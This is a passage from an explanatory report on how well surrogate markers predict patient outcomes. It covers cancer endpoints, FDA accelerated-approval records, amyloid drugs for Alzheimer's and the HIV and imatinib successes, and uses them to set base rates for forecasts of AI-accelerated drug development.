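Schwitzer (2026), in *What we can learn from “slam dunk” trials that failed*, quotes a report in the medical news outlet STAT that uses the two failures to rebut claims that AI will cure every disease. That goes too far, since a more capable system might have assessed the evidence better than the experts did. It might have flagged the borrowed estimate of how much lowering Lp(a) reduces risk as doubtful, or identified that ziltivekimab and the gene variant act differently. But reasoning could not have supplied the missing trial result, because before HORIZON nobody had lowered Lp(a) by this much in thousands of adults and counted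 their heart attacks.

### Questions for a forecaster

Anyone who expects a new marker to speed up a field of medicine should be able to answer these questions:

- Has any drug that improves the marker also helped patients in a randomised trial? For Lp(a), the answer is still no.
- How many classes of drug have passed that test, and have any failed it? A marker that has worked only for statins, say, might be a marker of what statins do.
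- Which outcome does it predict? HbA1c is a good guide to eye damage in diabetes and a poor one to deaths from heart disease.
- If the evidence is genetic, does the drug act on the same molecule in the same way as the gene variant? And how much of a lifelong benefit can a few years of treatment capture?
- How many people have taken the drug, and for how long? CAST exposed a deadly side effect in ten months because it more than doubled the death rate. Rosiglitazone's effect on heart attacks, if there is one, was small enough to stay in dispute for over a decade.
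- When will the first outcome trial report?

The last question matters most for a forecast with a deadline. HORIZON took nearly seven years, from enrolling its first patient in December 2019 to reporting results in November 2026. Ten years is enough time for one trial of that length, but not for a second that can't start until the first has results.

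## Checking markers against outcomes: cancer

Cancer trials can measure overall survival, the time until death from any cause, with little ambiguity. But in many cancers, patients now live for years after diagnosis, so most trials report an earlier endpoint first. This earlier endpoint predicts overall survival better in some cancers than in others, and in some the link has weakened as treatment has improved.

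### What the early endpoints measure

Tumour response is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Under the usual rules, radiologists choose up to five tumours on a patient's scans, add up their diameters, and record a response if the total falls by at least 30%. Progression-free survival is the time until that total grows by at least 20% from its lowest point, a new tumour appears, or the patient dies.

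When patients with early breast cancer take drugs before surgery, a complete response means pathologists find no invasive cancer in the tissue the surgeon removes. In blood cancers, doctors can look for minimal residual disease. Tests for it in multiple myeloma can find one cancer cell among 100,000 bone marrow cells.

The table gives rough times from the start of a patient's treatment.

| Endpoint | Usual time to a result | Usual wait for overall survival |
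|---|---|---|
| Tumour response | 2 to 4 months | 1 to 3 years in advanced cancers |
| Progression-free survival | 6 months to 2 years | 1 to 4 years in advanced cancers |
| Complete response before surgery | 4 to 6 months | 5 to 10 years |
| Minimal residual disease | 9 to 12 months | often 8 years or more in new myeloma |

Surrogates shorten whole trials by less than these gaps, because researchers still have to recruit patients. In 2019 Emerson Chen and colleagues estimated that using a surrogate instead of overall survival saved about 11 months on average. Surrogates save the most time in early-stage and slow-growing cancers, where patients live longest.

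### How well they predict survival

In 2015 Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed 36 publications that compared treatments' effects on an early endpoint with their effects on survival. Of the 65 correlations they found, about half were 0.7 or lower, which means an R² of at most about 0.5. Only 15 were 0.85 or higher. *Meeting Recap*, from the US advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, reports that the field generally looks for a trial-level R² near 0.7, with the lower end of its confidence interval above 0.5.

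The next table shows how much the link between markers and outcomes varies. The figures come from pooled analyses led by Marc Buyse and Qian Shi (colorectal cancer), Xavier Paoletti (stomach), Stefan Michiels, Tomasz Burzykowski and Patricia Cortazar (breast), Gideon Blumenthal (lung) and Stefan Suciu (melanoma).

| Cancer | Early endpoint | Trial-level R² with overall survival |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced colorectal, older chemotherapy | Progression-free survival | 0.98 |
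| Advanced colorectal, later trials | Progression-free survival | 0.46 |
| Melanoma after surgery, mostly interferon | Recurrence-free survival | 0.91 |
| Advanced stomach | Progression-free survival | 0.61 |
| Advanced breast, HER2-positive | Progression-free survival | 0.51 |
| Advanced breast, older chemotherapy | Progression-free survival | 0.23 |
| Early breast, drugs before surgery | Complete response | 0.24 |
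| Advanced lung (non-small-cell) | Tumour response | 0.09 |
| Advanced lung (non-small-cell) | Progression-free survival | 0.08 |

Several of these estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for stomach cancer ran from 0.04 to 1, and Burzykowski's team considered its breast cancer range too wide to be informative. The lung cancer result is harder to dismiss because Blumenthal's team at the FDA used 14 trials with more than 12,000 patients. Those trials also show that one surrogate can predict another without predicting survival. Effects on tumour response explained 89% of the variation in effects on progression-free survival, but almost none of the variation in effects on how long patients lived.

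The Institute for Progress describes progression-free survival as highly predictive of overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer and as having little validity in breast cancer. The difference was large in trials of older chemotherapy, but later colorectal trials have narrowed it.

### Bevacizumab in two cancers

Bevacizumab, which Genentech sells as Avastin, blocks a protein that tumours use to attract new blood vessels. In a colorectal cancer trial of 813 patients, published in 2004, adding it to chemotherapy raised median progression-free survival from 6.2 to 10.6 months. Median overall survival rose by about as much, from 15.6 to 20.3 months.

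The breast cancer trial, E2100, looked even better at first. It compared the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel alone with paclitaxel plus bevacizumab in 722 women with advanced disease. Median progression-free survival was 5.9 months with paclitaxel alone and 11.8 months with the combination. Median overall survival was 25.2 and 26.7 months, a difference that chance could explain. The FDA's outside advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval in December 2007, but the agency granted accelerated approval two months later and asked for more evidence.

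Genentech supplied two further trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, which paired bevacizumab with other chemotherapy drugs. The gains in median progression-free survival were smaller, at about one to three months, and neither trial showed that patients lived longer. Bevacizumab also caused severe high blood pressure, bleeding, heart failure and holes in the bowel in some patients. The advisers voted 12 to 1 in July 2010 to remove the breast cancer use from the label. Genentech contested the decision at a public hearing, where some patients testified that the drug was keeping them alive. The FDA commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, withdrew the approval in November 2011, almost four years after the FDA had granted it. European regulators reviewed the same trials and kept the approval for use with paclitaxel.

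A later analysis pooled the 2,447 patients from all three trials. Bevacizumab cut the rate of progression or death by 36% and raised median progression-free survival from 6.7 to 9.2 months. Median overall survival was 26.4 months without it and 26.7 months with it. The hazard ratio for death was 0.97, with a range of 0.86 to 1.08.

That range leaves more room for doubt than the usual account suggests. If patients had kept the full gain of two and a half months, median survival would have risen from 26.4 to 28.9 months, a hazard ratio of about 0.91, which the trials can't rule out. But they show that a large effect on tumour growth produced, at best, a small effect on survival, and the FDA had good reason to doubt that the benefit was worth the side effects.

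### Why slower growth may not mean longer life

Later treatment is probably the most common reason. The typical control patient lived roughly 9 months after progression in the colorectal trial and 19 months in E2100, so other drugs and chance had more time to affect survival in E2100.

Suppose, for example, that a drug extends the average time to progression from 6 to 9 months and has no effect afterwards. If patients then live another 2 months, average survival rises from 8 to 11 months, and by the sample-size formula used earlier for strokes, a trial would need about 310 deaths to detect the difference. If they live another 24 months, survival rises from 30 to 33 months, and the trial would need about 3,500 deaths. The drug adds three months of life in both cases, but few companies could run the second trial. The statisticians Kristine Broglio and Donald Berry made the same point with simulations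 in 2009. A weak association between an endpoint and survival can therefore mean that the endpoint is poor, or that patients lived too long after progression for the trials to detect a real survival benefit.

Crossover dilutes the comparison further. When a control patient's cancer progresses, doctors often switch that patient to the new drug. In a trial of crizotinib for lung cancers with a particular gene rearrangement, 84% of patients who started on chemotherapy later took crizotinib. Progression-free survival was clearly longer with crizotinib, but the hazard ratio for death was 0.76, with a confidence interval that included no effect. Adjusting for crossover gave a hazard ratio of 0.35, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about how the switchers would have fared without crizotinib, so the true figure is uncertain.

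One project combined more than 20 trials that measured circulating tumour DNA, fragments of a cancer's genes found in blood. Patients whose levels fell lived longer. At the trial level, clearing this DNA correlated with progression-free survival (R² of about 0.77), but correlations with overall survival were initially weak. Friends of Cancer Research gives crossover as the main explanation. That may well be right, but a marker that tracked tumour size without tracking survival would produce the same pattern. An FDA official told the group that the test was not yet a validated endpoint for approving drugs.

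Measurement can also bias progression-free survival. Doctors find progression only when they scan, so the recorded date is late by about half the gap between scans. If one group is scanned every 6 weeks and the other every 12, the second group gains about three weeks of apparent progression-free survival from the schedule alone. Doctors who know which drug a patient takes may also read an ambiguous scan too optimistically. This was a concern in E2100, which, unlike AVADO and RIBBON-1, had no placebo. But independent reviewers who reread the E2100 scans without knowing who had received bevacizumab also found that progression-free survival had roughly doubled.

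Immunotherapy can make a tumour look larger even when the treatment is working, because immune cells move into it. Larry Schwartz, a radiologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, told the Friends of Cancer Research meeting that AI could measure the volume of every tumour instead of the diameters of a few, and that tracking growth rates might reveal a drug's effect in far fewer patients. These measurements would make early trials faster and less biased, but they would not show how patients fare after progression or how many die of side effects.

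### When the treatment itself does harm

Side effects explain the most worrying cases. PI3K inhibitors block a protein that helps cancerous white blood cells survive. Several reached the market for slow-growing leukaemias and lymphomas between 2014 and 2021, some on tumour response alone.

In the DUO trial, 319 patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia or a closely related lymphoma took either duvelisib, a PI3K inhibitor, or an older antibody. Duvelisib cut the rate of progression or death by 48%, and the FDA approved it in 2018. In the five-year results, median overall survival was 52.3 months on duvelisib and 63.3 months on the antibody. The hazard ratio for death was 1.09, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.51, so duvelisib may have shortened lives or made no difference. Many patients on the antibody switched to duvelisib after their disease progressed, which makes the comparison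 harder to interpret.

Results from related drugs increased the concern. In 2016 Gilead stopped several trials of idelalisib, another PI3K inhibitor, after 7.4% of patients taking it had died, compared with 3.5% of controls. In 2022 TG Therapeutics withdrew a third, umbralisib, after updated results from a trial in which it had slowed progression suggested that more patients were dying on the drug than in the control group. The drugs disturb healthy immune cells as well as cancerous ones, and patients developed serious infections and inflammation of the lungs, bowel and liver. In April 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future approvals of PI3K inhibitors for blood cancers should be based on randomised trials.

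Progression-free survival counts deaths as well as progressions, but progressions usually far outnumber deaths, so a drug's effect on progression can hide the deaths it causes. Suppose that among 100 control patients, 60 progress and 2 die first, while among 100 on the new drug, 35 progress and 8 die first. The treated group has 43 events and the control group has 62, so the drug looks clearly better even though four times as many patients died before progressing. This trade-off is worst for people with slow-growing cancers, who might otherwise have lived with the disease for years.

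### Minimal residual disease in myeloma

Myeloma has one of the better-supported early endpoints in cancer, and it is among the cancers that most need one. In recent trials of newly diagnosed patients, most people on the best drug combinations were still free of progression after four years. Waiting for half of them to progress would take far longer than that, and waiting for survival results would take longer still.

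In 2020 Nikhil Munshi and colleagues pooled 44 studies with about 8,100 patients and found that those with no detectable residual disease progressed or died at a third of the rate of those who tested positive. This patient-level association could simply reflect milder disease. Ola Landgren and colleagues compared treatment effects on residual disease at 12 months with effects on progression-free survival in eight randomised trials with about 4,900 patients. The trial-level R² was 0.67 by one method and 0.84 by another. Qian Shi and the international i2TEAMM group pooled 11 trials and found a similar R² of about 0.7.

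On 12 April 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 12 to 0 that the evidence supported using minimal residual disease as an endpoint for accelerated approval. The vote made it a "reasonably likely" surrogate, which seems about right. Its trial-level correlations are good compared with those of other cancer surrogates, but they have wide margins of error and are with progression-free survival, not overall survival.

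BELLINI, a trial of venetoclax in relapsed myeloma, shows that early endpoints can improve while survival gets worse. Of the patients who took venetoclax with standard drugs, 13% had no detectable residual disease, compared with 1% on placebo. Progression-free survival was 22.4 months on venetoclax and 11.5 months on placebo. But when the FDA warned doctors in March 2019, 41 of 194 patients on venetoclax had died (21%), compared with 11 of 97 on placebo (11%). Many of the deaths were from infections.

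Bristol Myers Squibb's iberdomide was the first drug to benefit from the advisers' vote. The FDA (2026) granted it accelerated approval on 13 August for patients whose myeloma had come back or resisted treatment. The main measure was a complete response with no detectable residual disease. In the first 420 patients to join the relevant groups, 41% of those on the iberdomide combination achieved this, compared with 21% on an existing combination, after a median follow-up of 16 months. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Grants Accelerated Approval to Bristol Myers Squibb’s Zenbexus for Multiple Myeloma*, the company calls it the first approval in relapsed myeloma based on this endpoint. The patient group Blood Cancer United describes it as the FDA's first use of the new approach.

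The approval came 28 months after the vote, though iberdomide's trial was already under way. Teja reports in *FDA Accepts BMS's NDA for Iberdomide in RRMM* that the trial has progression-free survival as a second main endpoint and is also tracking overall survival. This design saves time because patients can get the drug early and the company doesn't have to recruit a new group to find out whether the early result was right.

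### Intismeran and the wait for survival data

The most advanced cancer treatment made with the help of AI is intismeran, which Merck and Moderna tailor to each patient. They sequence the patient's tumour and use AI to choose up to 34 of its mutations that the immune system might recognise. They then make an mRNA injection that prompts immune cells to attack cells carrying those mutations.

The phase 3 trial, INTerpath-001, enrolled 1,137 patients with high-risk melanoma after surgeons had completely removed their tumours. All received pembrolizumab, a standard immunotherapy, and two thirds also received intismeran while the rest got a placebo. The main endpoint was recurrence-free survival, which The ASCO Post defines as the time until the cancer returns anywhere in the body or the patient dies of any cause.

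OncLive's *Adjuvant Intismeran Autogene Plus Pembrolizumab Improves RFS and DMFS in Melanoma* (2026) reports results after a median of about two years. At two years, 82.2% of patients on intismeran were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.58 (range 0.45 to 0.75). Cancer also spread to distant parts of the body less often, with a hazard ratio of 0.62. Intismeran showed no benefit in the first six months, probably because patients waited a median of 64 days for their first dose and the immune response takes time to build. After six months the hazard ratio was 0.42.

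This is a strong result. Staying free of cancer matters to patients in itself, since a recurrence can mean more surgery, more drugs and a worse outlook. The trial also had a placebo, but half the patients on intismeran developed a fever, compared with 8% of the others, so some patients and doctors could probably guess who was getting intismeran.

AI's contribution is harder to judge because the control group got a placebo, not an injection with targets chosen without AI. Primack and Rychlewski describe this use of AI as decision-making for individual patients more than wholesale drug development. The trial also did not compare intismeran with immunotherapy given before surgery. Steinzor (2026), in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, reports that analysts at RBC Capital Markets thought that approach might work about as well at lower cost. Analysts at the bank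 BMO warned against assuming that intismeran will work in other cancers.

Longer survival is the main thing left to prove. The hazard ratio for death was 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 1.31. An interval that wide implies that only about 60 patients had died. Eight patients on intismeran and none on placebo died of adverse events. Investigators attributed none of the eight deaths to intismeran, and two occurred before the patient's first dose. If intismeran were harmless, the other six deaths would all fall in the larger intismeran group about 9% of the time, so the imbalance is weak evidence of harm. An earlier trial, which also gave intismeran to two thirds of its patients, had seven deaths in each group after five years, according to HMP Global Learning Network. That is encouraging, but 14 deaths are too few to be strong evidence.

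Past melanoma trials suggest that intismeran will probably improve survival. In Suciu's analysis, a hazard ratio of 0.77 or lower for recurrence predicted some survival benefit, and even the unfavourable end of intismeran's range, 0.75, meets that threshold. However, the threshold comes mainly from trials of interferon, run when doctors could do little for melanoma that had spread. In a more recent trial, COMBI-AD, two targeted drugs given after surgery cut the rate of recurrence or death by 48%, but after up to ten years the hazard ratio for death was 0.80, with a range of 0.62 to 1.01.

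If intismeran cuts deaths by 40%, the trial will need about 135 deaths to show it reliably. At the rate so far, that would take until about 2029. If it cuts them by 23%, as the early figures suggest, the trial would need about 520 deaths, nearly half of the patients enrolled. Far fewer may die, in which case the trial may never show whether intismeran lengthens lives.

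## Reading the FDA's accelerated approval record

In August the FDA approved the myeloma drug iberdomide based on a bone marrow test. This is one of more than 300 approvals the agency has granted before anyone knew whether the drug helped patients. The FDA required a confirmatory trial in each case, and those trials give a rough idea of how often a drug that improves a plausible marker goes on to benefit patients.

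### How the route works

In the late 1980s, people with AIDS were dying while researchers ran trials of promising drugs long enough to count deaths. Patients demanded earlier access, and in 1992 the FDA issued a rule that allowed it. Congress later put the rule into law.

A drug qualifies for accelerated approval if it treats a serious condition, offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments, and improves a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. An early clinical outcome can be used instead of a marker. The company still has to show convincingly that its drug changes the marker. The FDA accepts more uncertainty only about whether that change will benefit patients, and the law sets no numerical threshold for "reasonably likely".

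The trials behind these approvals are often small. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. The typical trial had 143 patients. Of the 102 trials, 70 had no control group and 86 relied mainly on tumour response. Tumours rarely shrink without treatment, so doctors can measure response without a control group, but they can't tell whether patients lived longer than they otherwise would have.

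For years, many confirmatory trials ran late. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites a 2022 federal audit which found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished trials, 35 had trials past their original completion date. Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. The company also has little reason to hurry, because the result could lead to the drug's withdrawal.

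In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and withdraw a drug faster if the trial fails. Companies must now report their progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA issued draft guidance in December 2024 and later explained that, to count as under way, a trial must have started enrolling, be making progress and have a realistic completion date. Labels must describe what remains uncertain about the benefit. For cancer drugs, the agency prefers randomised trials, and it has explained how one trial can supply both the early result and the confirmation, as in iberdomide's case.

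Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to speed conversion. In the cancer approvals that Tibau and colleagues studied, conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was already running and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Some of that gap may reflect better-organised companies or easier diseases.

### What became of the approvals

The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 approvals up to 30 June 2025, compared with 253 in the 2020 edition. The agency therefore granted about 9 a year up to 2020 and about 18 a year afterwards. It still uses the route regularly, most recently for cancer drugs such as camizestrant, a treatment for some advanced breast cancers (The Cancer Letter, *FDA grants accelerated approval to camizestrant combination for HR+ metastatic breast cancer*, September 2026).

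Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* has a slightly higher count, 344 by the end of 2024, probably because it includes vaccines, which a different part of the FDA approves. Each use of a drug counts separately, so a drug for five cancers can appear five times. The table also includes figures from three other studies. Tibau and colleagues covers cancer approvals. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) follows a smaller group of cancer approvals for more than five years. The third study, reported by AJMC, covers 50 products outside cancer.

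| Approvals | Total | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases, 1992–2024 | 344 | 189 (55%) | 45 (13%) | 110 (32%) |
| Cancer, 1992–2022 | 166 | 102 (61%) | 30 (18%) | 34 (20%) |
| Cancer, 2013–2017 | 46 | 29 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (15%) |
| Outside cancer, 2013–2024 | 50 | 19 (38%) | 3 (6%) | 28 (56%) |

The 13% in the top row understates how often drugs fail, because a third of the cases have no outcome yet. Companies withdrew 19% of the 234 cases with an outcome. Of the 110 open cases, 87 date from the last five years of the count.

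In cancer, conversion takes a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years, according to Tibau and colleagues. It is less clear whether the process is getting faster. *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals* gives a median time to full approval of 45.9 months for the years up to 2014 and 33.6 months since. But the later figure leaves out the slowest recent cases because it covers only drugs that have already converted. Liu and colleagues found that the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years among cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2017.

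Outside cancer, the wait can be very long. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, because the drug slightly raised levels of a missing muscle protein. The agency's scientific staff and outside advisers had opposed the approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* notes that the agency then approved three similar drugs based on the same marker, although no completed study had confirmed a benefit from any of them. In November 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta, announced that a confirmatory trial of two of the later drugs had missed its main goal.

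### Full approval without proof of benefit

In 2018 FDA officials published a review of 25 years of accelerated approvals in cancer. They wrote that a majority of the drugs had gone on to demonstrate a clinical benefit and that only 5% had left the market, as Mezher (2018), in *Accelerated Approval in Oncology*, reported. The oncologist Bishal Gyawali and colleagues then checked what the confirmatory trials had measured. They looked at 93 cancer uses approved between December 1992 and May 2017, and Maestro Database's *Assessment of the clinical benefit of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2019) gives the breakdown:

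- 19 had improved overall survival.
- 19 had improved the same surrogate as before.
- 20 had improved a different surrogate.

The other 35 had no positive confirmatory result. Only a third of the 58 drugs with a successful confirmatory trial had been shown to help patients live longer. In *Only 1 in 5 Cancer Drugs Receiving FDA Accelerated Approval* (2019), Gyawali objected that the remaining trials confirmed an effect on a surrogate, not a clinical benefit.

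In a typical case, a drug would receive accelerated approval because it shrinks tumours, then full approval because it delays their regrowth. The second result adds less evidence of benefit than it seems to, because both surrogates can improve together without patients living longer, as in lung cancer.

Liu and colleagues followed the drugs for longer and counted better quality of life as well as longer survival. After more than five years, 20 of the 46 cancer uses they studied (43%) had shown at least one of these benefits, 19 (41%) had shown neither, and results were pending for 7. According to MDedge, 9 of the 29 uses with full approval had received it based on surrogates alone. One was pembrolizumab for advanced head and neck cancer, which the FDA converted to full approval based on how many tumours shrank and for how long.

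The FDA also loses influence when it converts an approval. Edward Cliff, who co-wrote the study, said in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* that conversion makes it harder to get further trials finished on time and to withdraw the drug.

A trial that finds a real benefit may still not show that the drug helps the patients it was first approved for. In a larger set of 48 conversions, Liu and colleagues found that 30 were for a different use from the one the FDA had first approved, often an earlier stage of treatment. Companies have good reason to run trials this way, because newly diagnosed patients can't yet get the drug outside the trial. But a drug that helps them may do less for people whose cancer has already resisted several treatments.

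The unproven drugs may still work. When the FDA converted the 102 approvals in Tibau and colleagues' study, only 35 of the trials had reported on quality of life. Of those, 14 had found an improvement, and the effect in the rest of the 102 was unknown. Longer follow-up may show that some of the unproven drugs extend lives, and in other cases later treatment will have hidden a real effect.

### Surrogates outside the accelerated route

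Accelerated approval requires the company to check later whether patients live longer or better. Regular approval doesn't, so surrogates with weak support may escape any follow-up. A study in *JAMA* in July 2026 found that most adult cancer approvals over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to a new use on the basis of a surrogate. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that the researchers worried that the FDA uses the accelerated route too little.

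The results for all cancer approvals are similar to those for accelerated ones. According to *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, of 392 uses that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2023, 32% had been shown to improve survival by the time of the analysis. Another 28% had failed to do so when tested, 33% had not been tested for it, and 7% had left the market.

Since 2018, the FDA has published a table of accepted surrogates, which companies use to plan trials. It covers more than 200 markers, including those for cancer, but doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is for each one. The 2024 review mentioned earlier, led by Joshua Wallach, examined 37 of these markers, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. Only 3 had consistently strong support, and 22 had no published analysis that pooled trials. The FDA accepts 17 of the 37 for traditional approval (Discoveries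 in Health Policy, 2024), so the gaps in evidence extend beyond the markers that the agency treats as provisional.

The lack of a published analysis doesn't show that a marker is a poor surrogate. For some of these diseases there may be too few trials to pool, and the FDA has said that it also uses biological evidence and its own unpublished analyses. But outsiders can't assess those unpublished analyses. Wallach told RAPS that the field has no gold standard for judging surrogates, and his co-author Joseph Ross suggested that the agency publish a summary of the evidence for each marker.

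The FDA may be moving in that direction. In October 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said that it would compare past surrogates with what later happened to patients, in cancer and other diseases, according to BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh's biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025). He also asked companies to avoid trials in which control patients switch to the new drug. That would make survival results easier to interpret, but it would be worse for the patients who would have switched.

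### Amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

The most disputed accelerated approval relied on amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Scans can measure it years before symptoms appear. There was a strong case that amyloid causes the disease, since rare gene mutations that increase it lead to Alzheimer's in middle age. But the Institute for Progress points out that by 2021 several large trials had shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline.

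Biogen's antibody aducanumab went through two nearly identical trials with about 3,300 patients in total. The company stopped both in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. When it added data collected since that analysis, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial but had done slightly worse in the other. The drug reduced amyloid in both trials, by 71% and 59%.

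None of the FDA's outside advisers voted that the positive trial was enough. The agency's statisticians found no link between changes in patients' amyloid and their clinical results. The FDA still granted accelerated approval on 7 June 2021, with amyloid as the surrogate, and gave Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial. Three advisers resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay only for patients in approved trials. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would give up the drug, and the FDA dates the withdrawal to November.

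By then two similar antibodies had done better. Eisai and Biogen's lecanemab received accelerated approval on 6 January 2023 and full approval on 6 July. Its confirmatory trial had already reported success in September 2022, so the surrogate brought the approval forward by only a few months. The surrogate did not speed up the approval of Eli Lilly's donanemab. The FDA refused it accelerated approval in January 2023 because too few patients had taken the drug for a year, and approved it fully in July 2024 after a trial that measured memory and daily function.

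The table compares these drugs with gantenerumab, an antibody that Roche abandoned. Amyloid is measured in centiloids, a scale where 0 is typical of a healthy young brain and 100 is typical of mild Alzheimer's. The last column gives the difference from placebo on an 18-point scale of memory and daily function.

| Drug | Patients | Length | Amyloid removed | Decline avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
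| Gantenerumab, first trial | 985 | 27 months | 66 | 0.31 (could be chance) |
| Gantenerumab, second trial | 980 | 27 months | 56 | 0.19 (could be chance) |
| Lecanemab | 1,795 | 18 months | 59 | 0.45 |
| Donanemab | 1,736 | 17 months | 86 | 0.70 |

Gantenerumab removed about as much amyloid as lecanemab, but more slowly, so its patients spent less of the trial with low amyloid levels. That could explain its weaker results. Together, the trials suggest that clearing plaque slows the disease somewhat. But verubecestat, a pill that stops the body making amyloid, left people with early symptoms slightly worse off than placebo did. Amyloid reduction may therefore predict benefit fairly well for antibodies that clear plaque quickly, but poorly for other kinds of drug.

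The benefits are modest. Lecanemab slowed decline by 27% over 18 months and donanemab by 29% over 17, which delays the disease by about five months in each case. Some researchers think a patient or relative would notice only a change of a point or more on the 18-point scale used to measure decline. Others reply that this threshold was meant for individuals, not for average differences between groups, and that the benefit might grow with longer treatment. Scans also showed brain swelling in 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab. Most patients with swelling had no symptoms, but a few died.

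A stronger drug of the same kind could not add much, because donanemab had already cleared the amyloid plaques in about three quarters of its patients by the end of the trial, and their disease kept advancing. For AI to produce much larger effects in Alzheimer's, it would have to help find a different target, and amyloid scans might be little help in judging whether a drug for that target works.

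### HIV and leukaemia, the successes

The first accelerated approvals of HIV drugs relied on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. These counts were a mediocre guide to whether a drug would prolong life. In the Concorde trial, published in the early 1990s, 1,749 infected people without symptoms took zidovudine either immediately or only once they fell ill. Those who started immediately had higher CD4 counts for years but did not live longer.

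In the mid-1990s laboratories learned to measure the amount of virus in the blood, and a new class of drugs reduced it dramatically. The FDA approved several of them within months. Clinical proof also came quickly. In a trial of 1,156 patients, adding one of the new drugs, indinavir, to two older ones cut the rate of AIDS or death from 11% to 6%, and researchers stopped the trial after a median of 38 weeks. The US death rate from HIV fell by almost half in 1997. That year the FDA's advisers agreed that lasting suppression of the virus could support full approval, and later HIV drugs have not needed new trials that count deaths.

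Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, was an equally clear success. A single genetic fault drives this cancer, and imatinib blocks the protein the faulty gene makes. The first patient took it in 1998. In one of the trials behind its approval, the share of bone marrow cells carrying the fault fell sharply in 60% of 454 patients whose earlier treatment had failed. The FDA granted accelerated approval in May 2001, less than three years after the first dose.

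Imatinib's main trial showed only a small difference in survival. It compared imatinib with the older treatment, interferon plus chemotherapy, in 1,106 newly diagnosed patients. After ten years, 83% of the imatinib group were alive, compared with 79% of the control group. But two thirds of the control patients had switched to imatinib, typically within a year. Before imatinib, roughly half of patients died within five or six years, so few doctors doubt that it saves lives. A count that requires a survival difference in the confirmatory trial could therefore miss a highly effective drug.

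In both diseases the marker measured the cause itself, or something very close to it, and the drugs changed it enormously. It is easier to recognize such a marker in hindsight, since amyloid also looked like the cause of Alzheimer's and antibodies also removed most of it. HIV differed because patients were dying fast enough for a trial to check the marker in under a year.

### What patients gain from earlier access

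When a drug works, waiting for proof before approving it leads to avoidable deaths. Merck estimates that accelerated approval made its immunotherapy pembrolizumab available about three years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs through this route had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues made a more detailed estimate for Medicare in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025). Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 Medicare patients received a cancer drug for a use that had only accelerated approval at the time. They gained about 76,000 years of life, or five months each on average. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain: pembrolizumab and pemetrexed in lung cancer, and nivolumab in melanoma. More than half of the patients took a drug with no proven survival benefit,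 and 17% took one for a use that the company later withdrew.

Early access cost Medicare an extra $20 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The cost per year of life gained was $26,000 in melanoma and $4.5 million in breast cancer. The study didn't count improvements in quality of life, and it had to extrapolate trial results to older and often frailer patients.

These results support keeping accelerated approval. A few very good drugs can add enough years of life to make up for many disappointing ones, and nobody can reliably identify the good ones in advance. But they also show that counting every accelerated approval as equal progress would be misleading.

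### A base rate, and its biases

If AI helped companies win accelerated approval for 100 cancer drugs, and those drugs fared like the 46 in Liu and colleagues' study, 43 would be shown to help patients live longer or better within about six years. Another 20 would have full approval without that evidence, 22 would be off the market, and 15 would still have only accelerated approval. A forecaster who counted every full approval as a success would report 63, nearly 50% more than the number shown to help patients.

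The 43% is based on only 46 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 58%. Still, 43% seems low for a standard of "reasonably likely". Even if all seven unfinished trials succeeded, the share would reach only 59%.

A ten-year deadline lowers the count further. According to Tibau and colleagues, drugs that improved survival took a median of 2.2 years to go from accelerated to full approval. If the 100 approvals came evenly over the decade, about 22 would come too late to complete that step before the deadline, and about 34 of the 100 would have a proven benefit by then.

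This base rate comes from cancer, which accounted for more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. It may be a poor guide to other diseases. Only 9 of the 50 products outside cancer have so far received full approval based on a clinical outcome, but more than half are still pending, and 12 of the 50 are vaccines, which prevent disease in healthy people.

The record also leaves out drugs that failed before approval. A drug enters it only after improving a marker and persuading the FDA. Gantenerumab cleared amyloid without clearly helping patients, but it never won approval, so no approval statistic includes it. The 43% is therefore the success rate of drugs that the FDA selected, and the rate for all drugs that improve a marker is probably lower. Multiplying the 43% by the number of candidates that AI produces would overestimate successes even more, because most candidates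 never reach an application.

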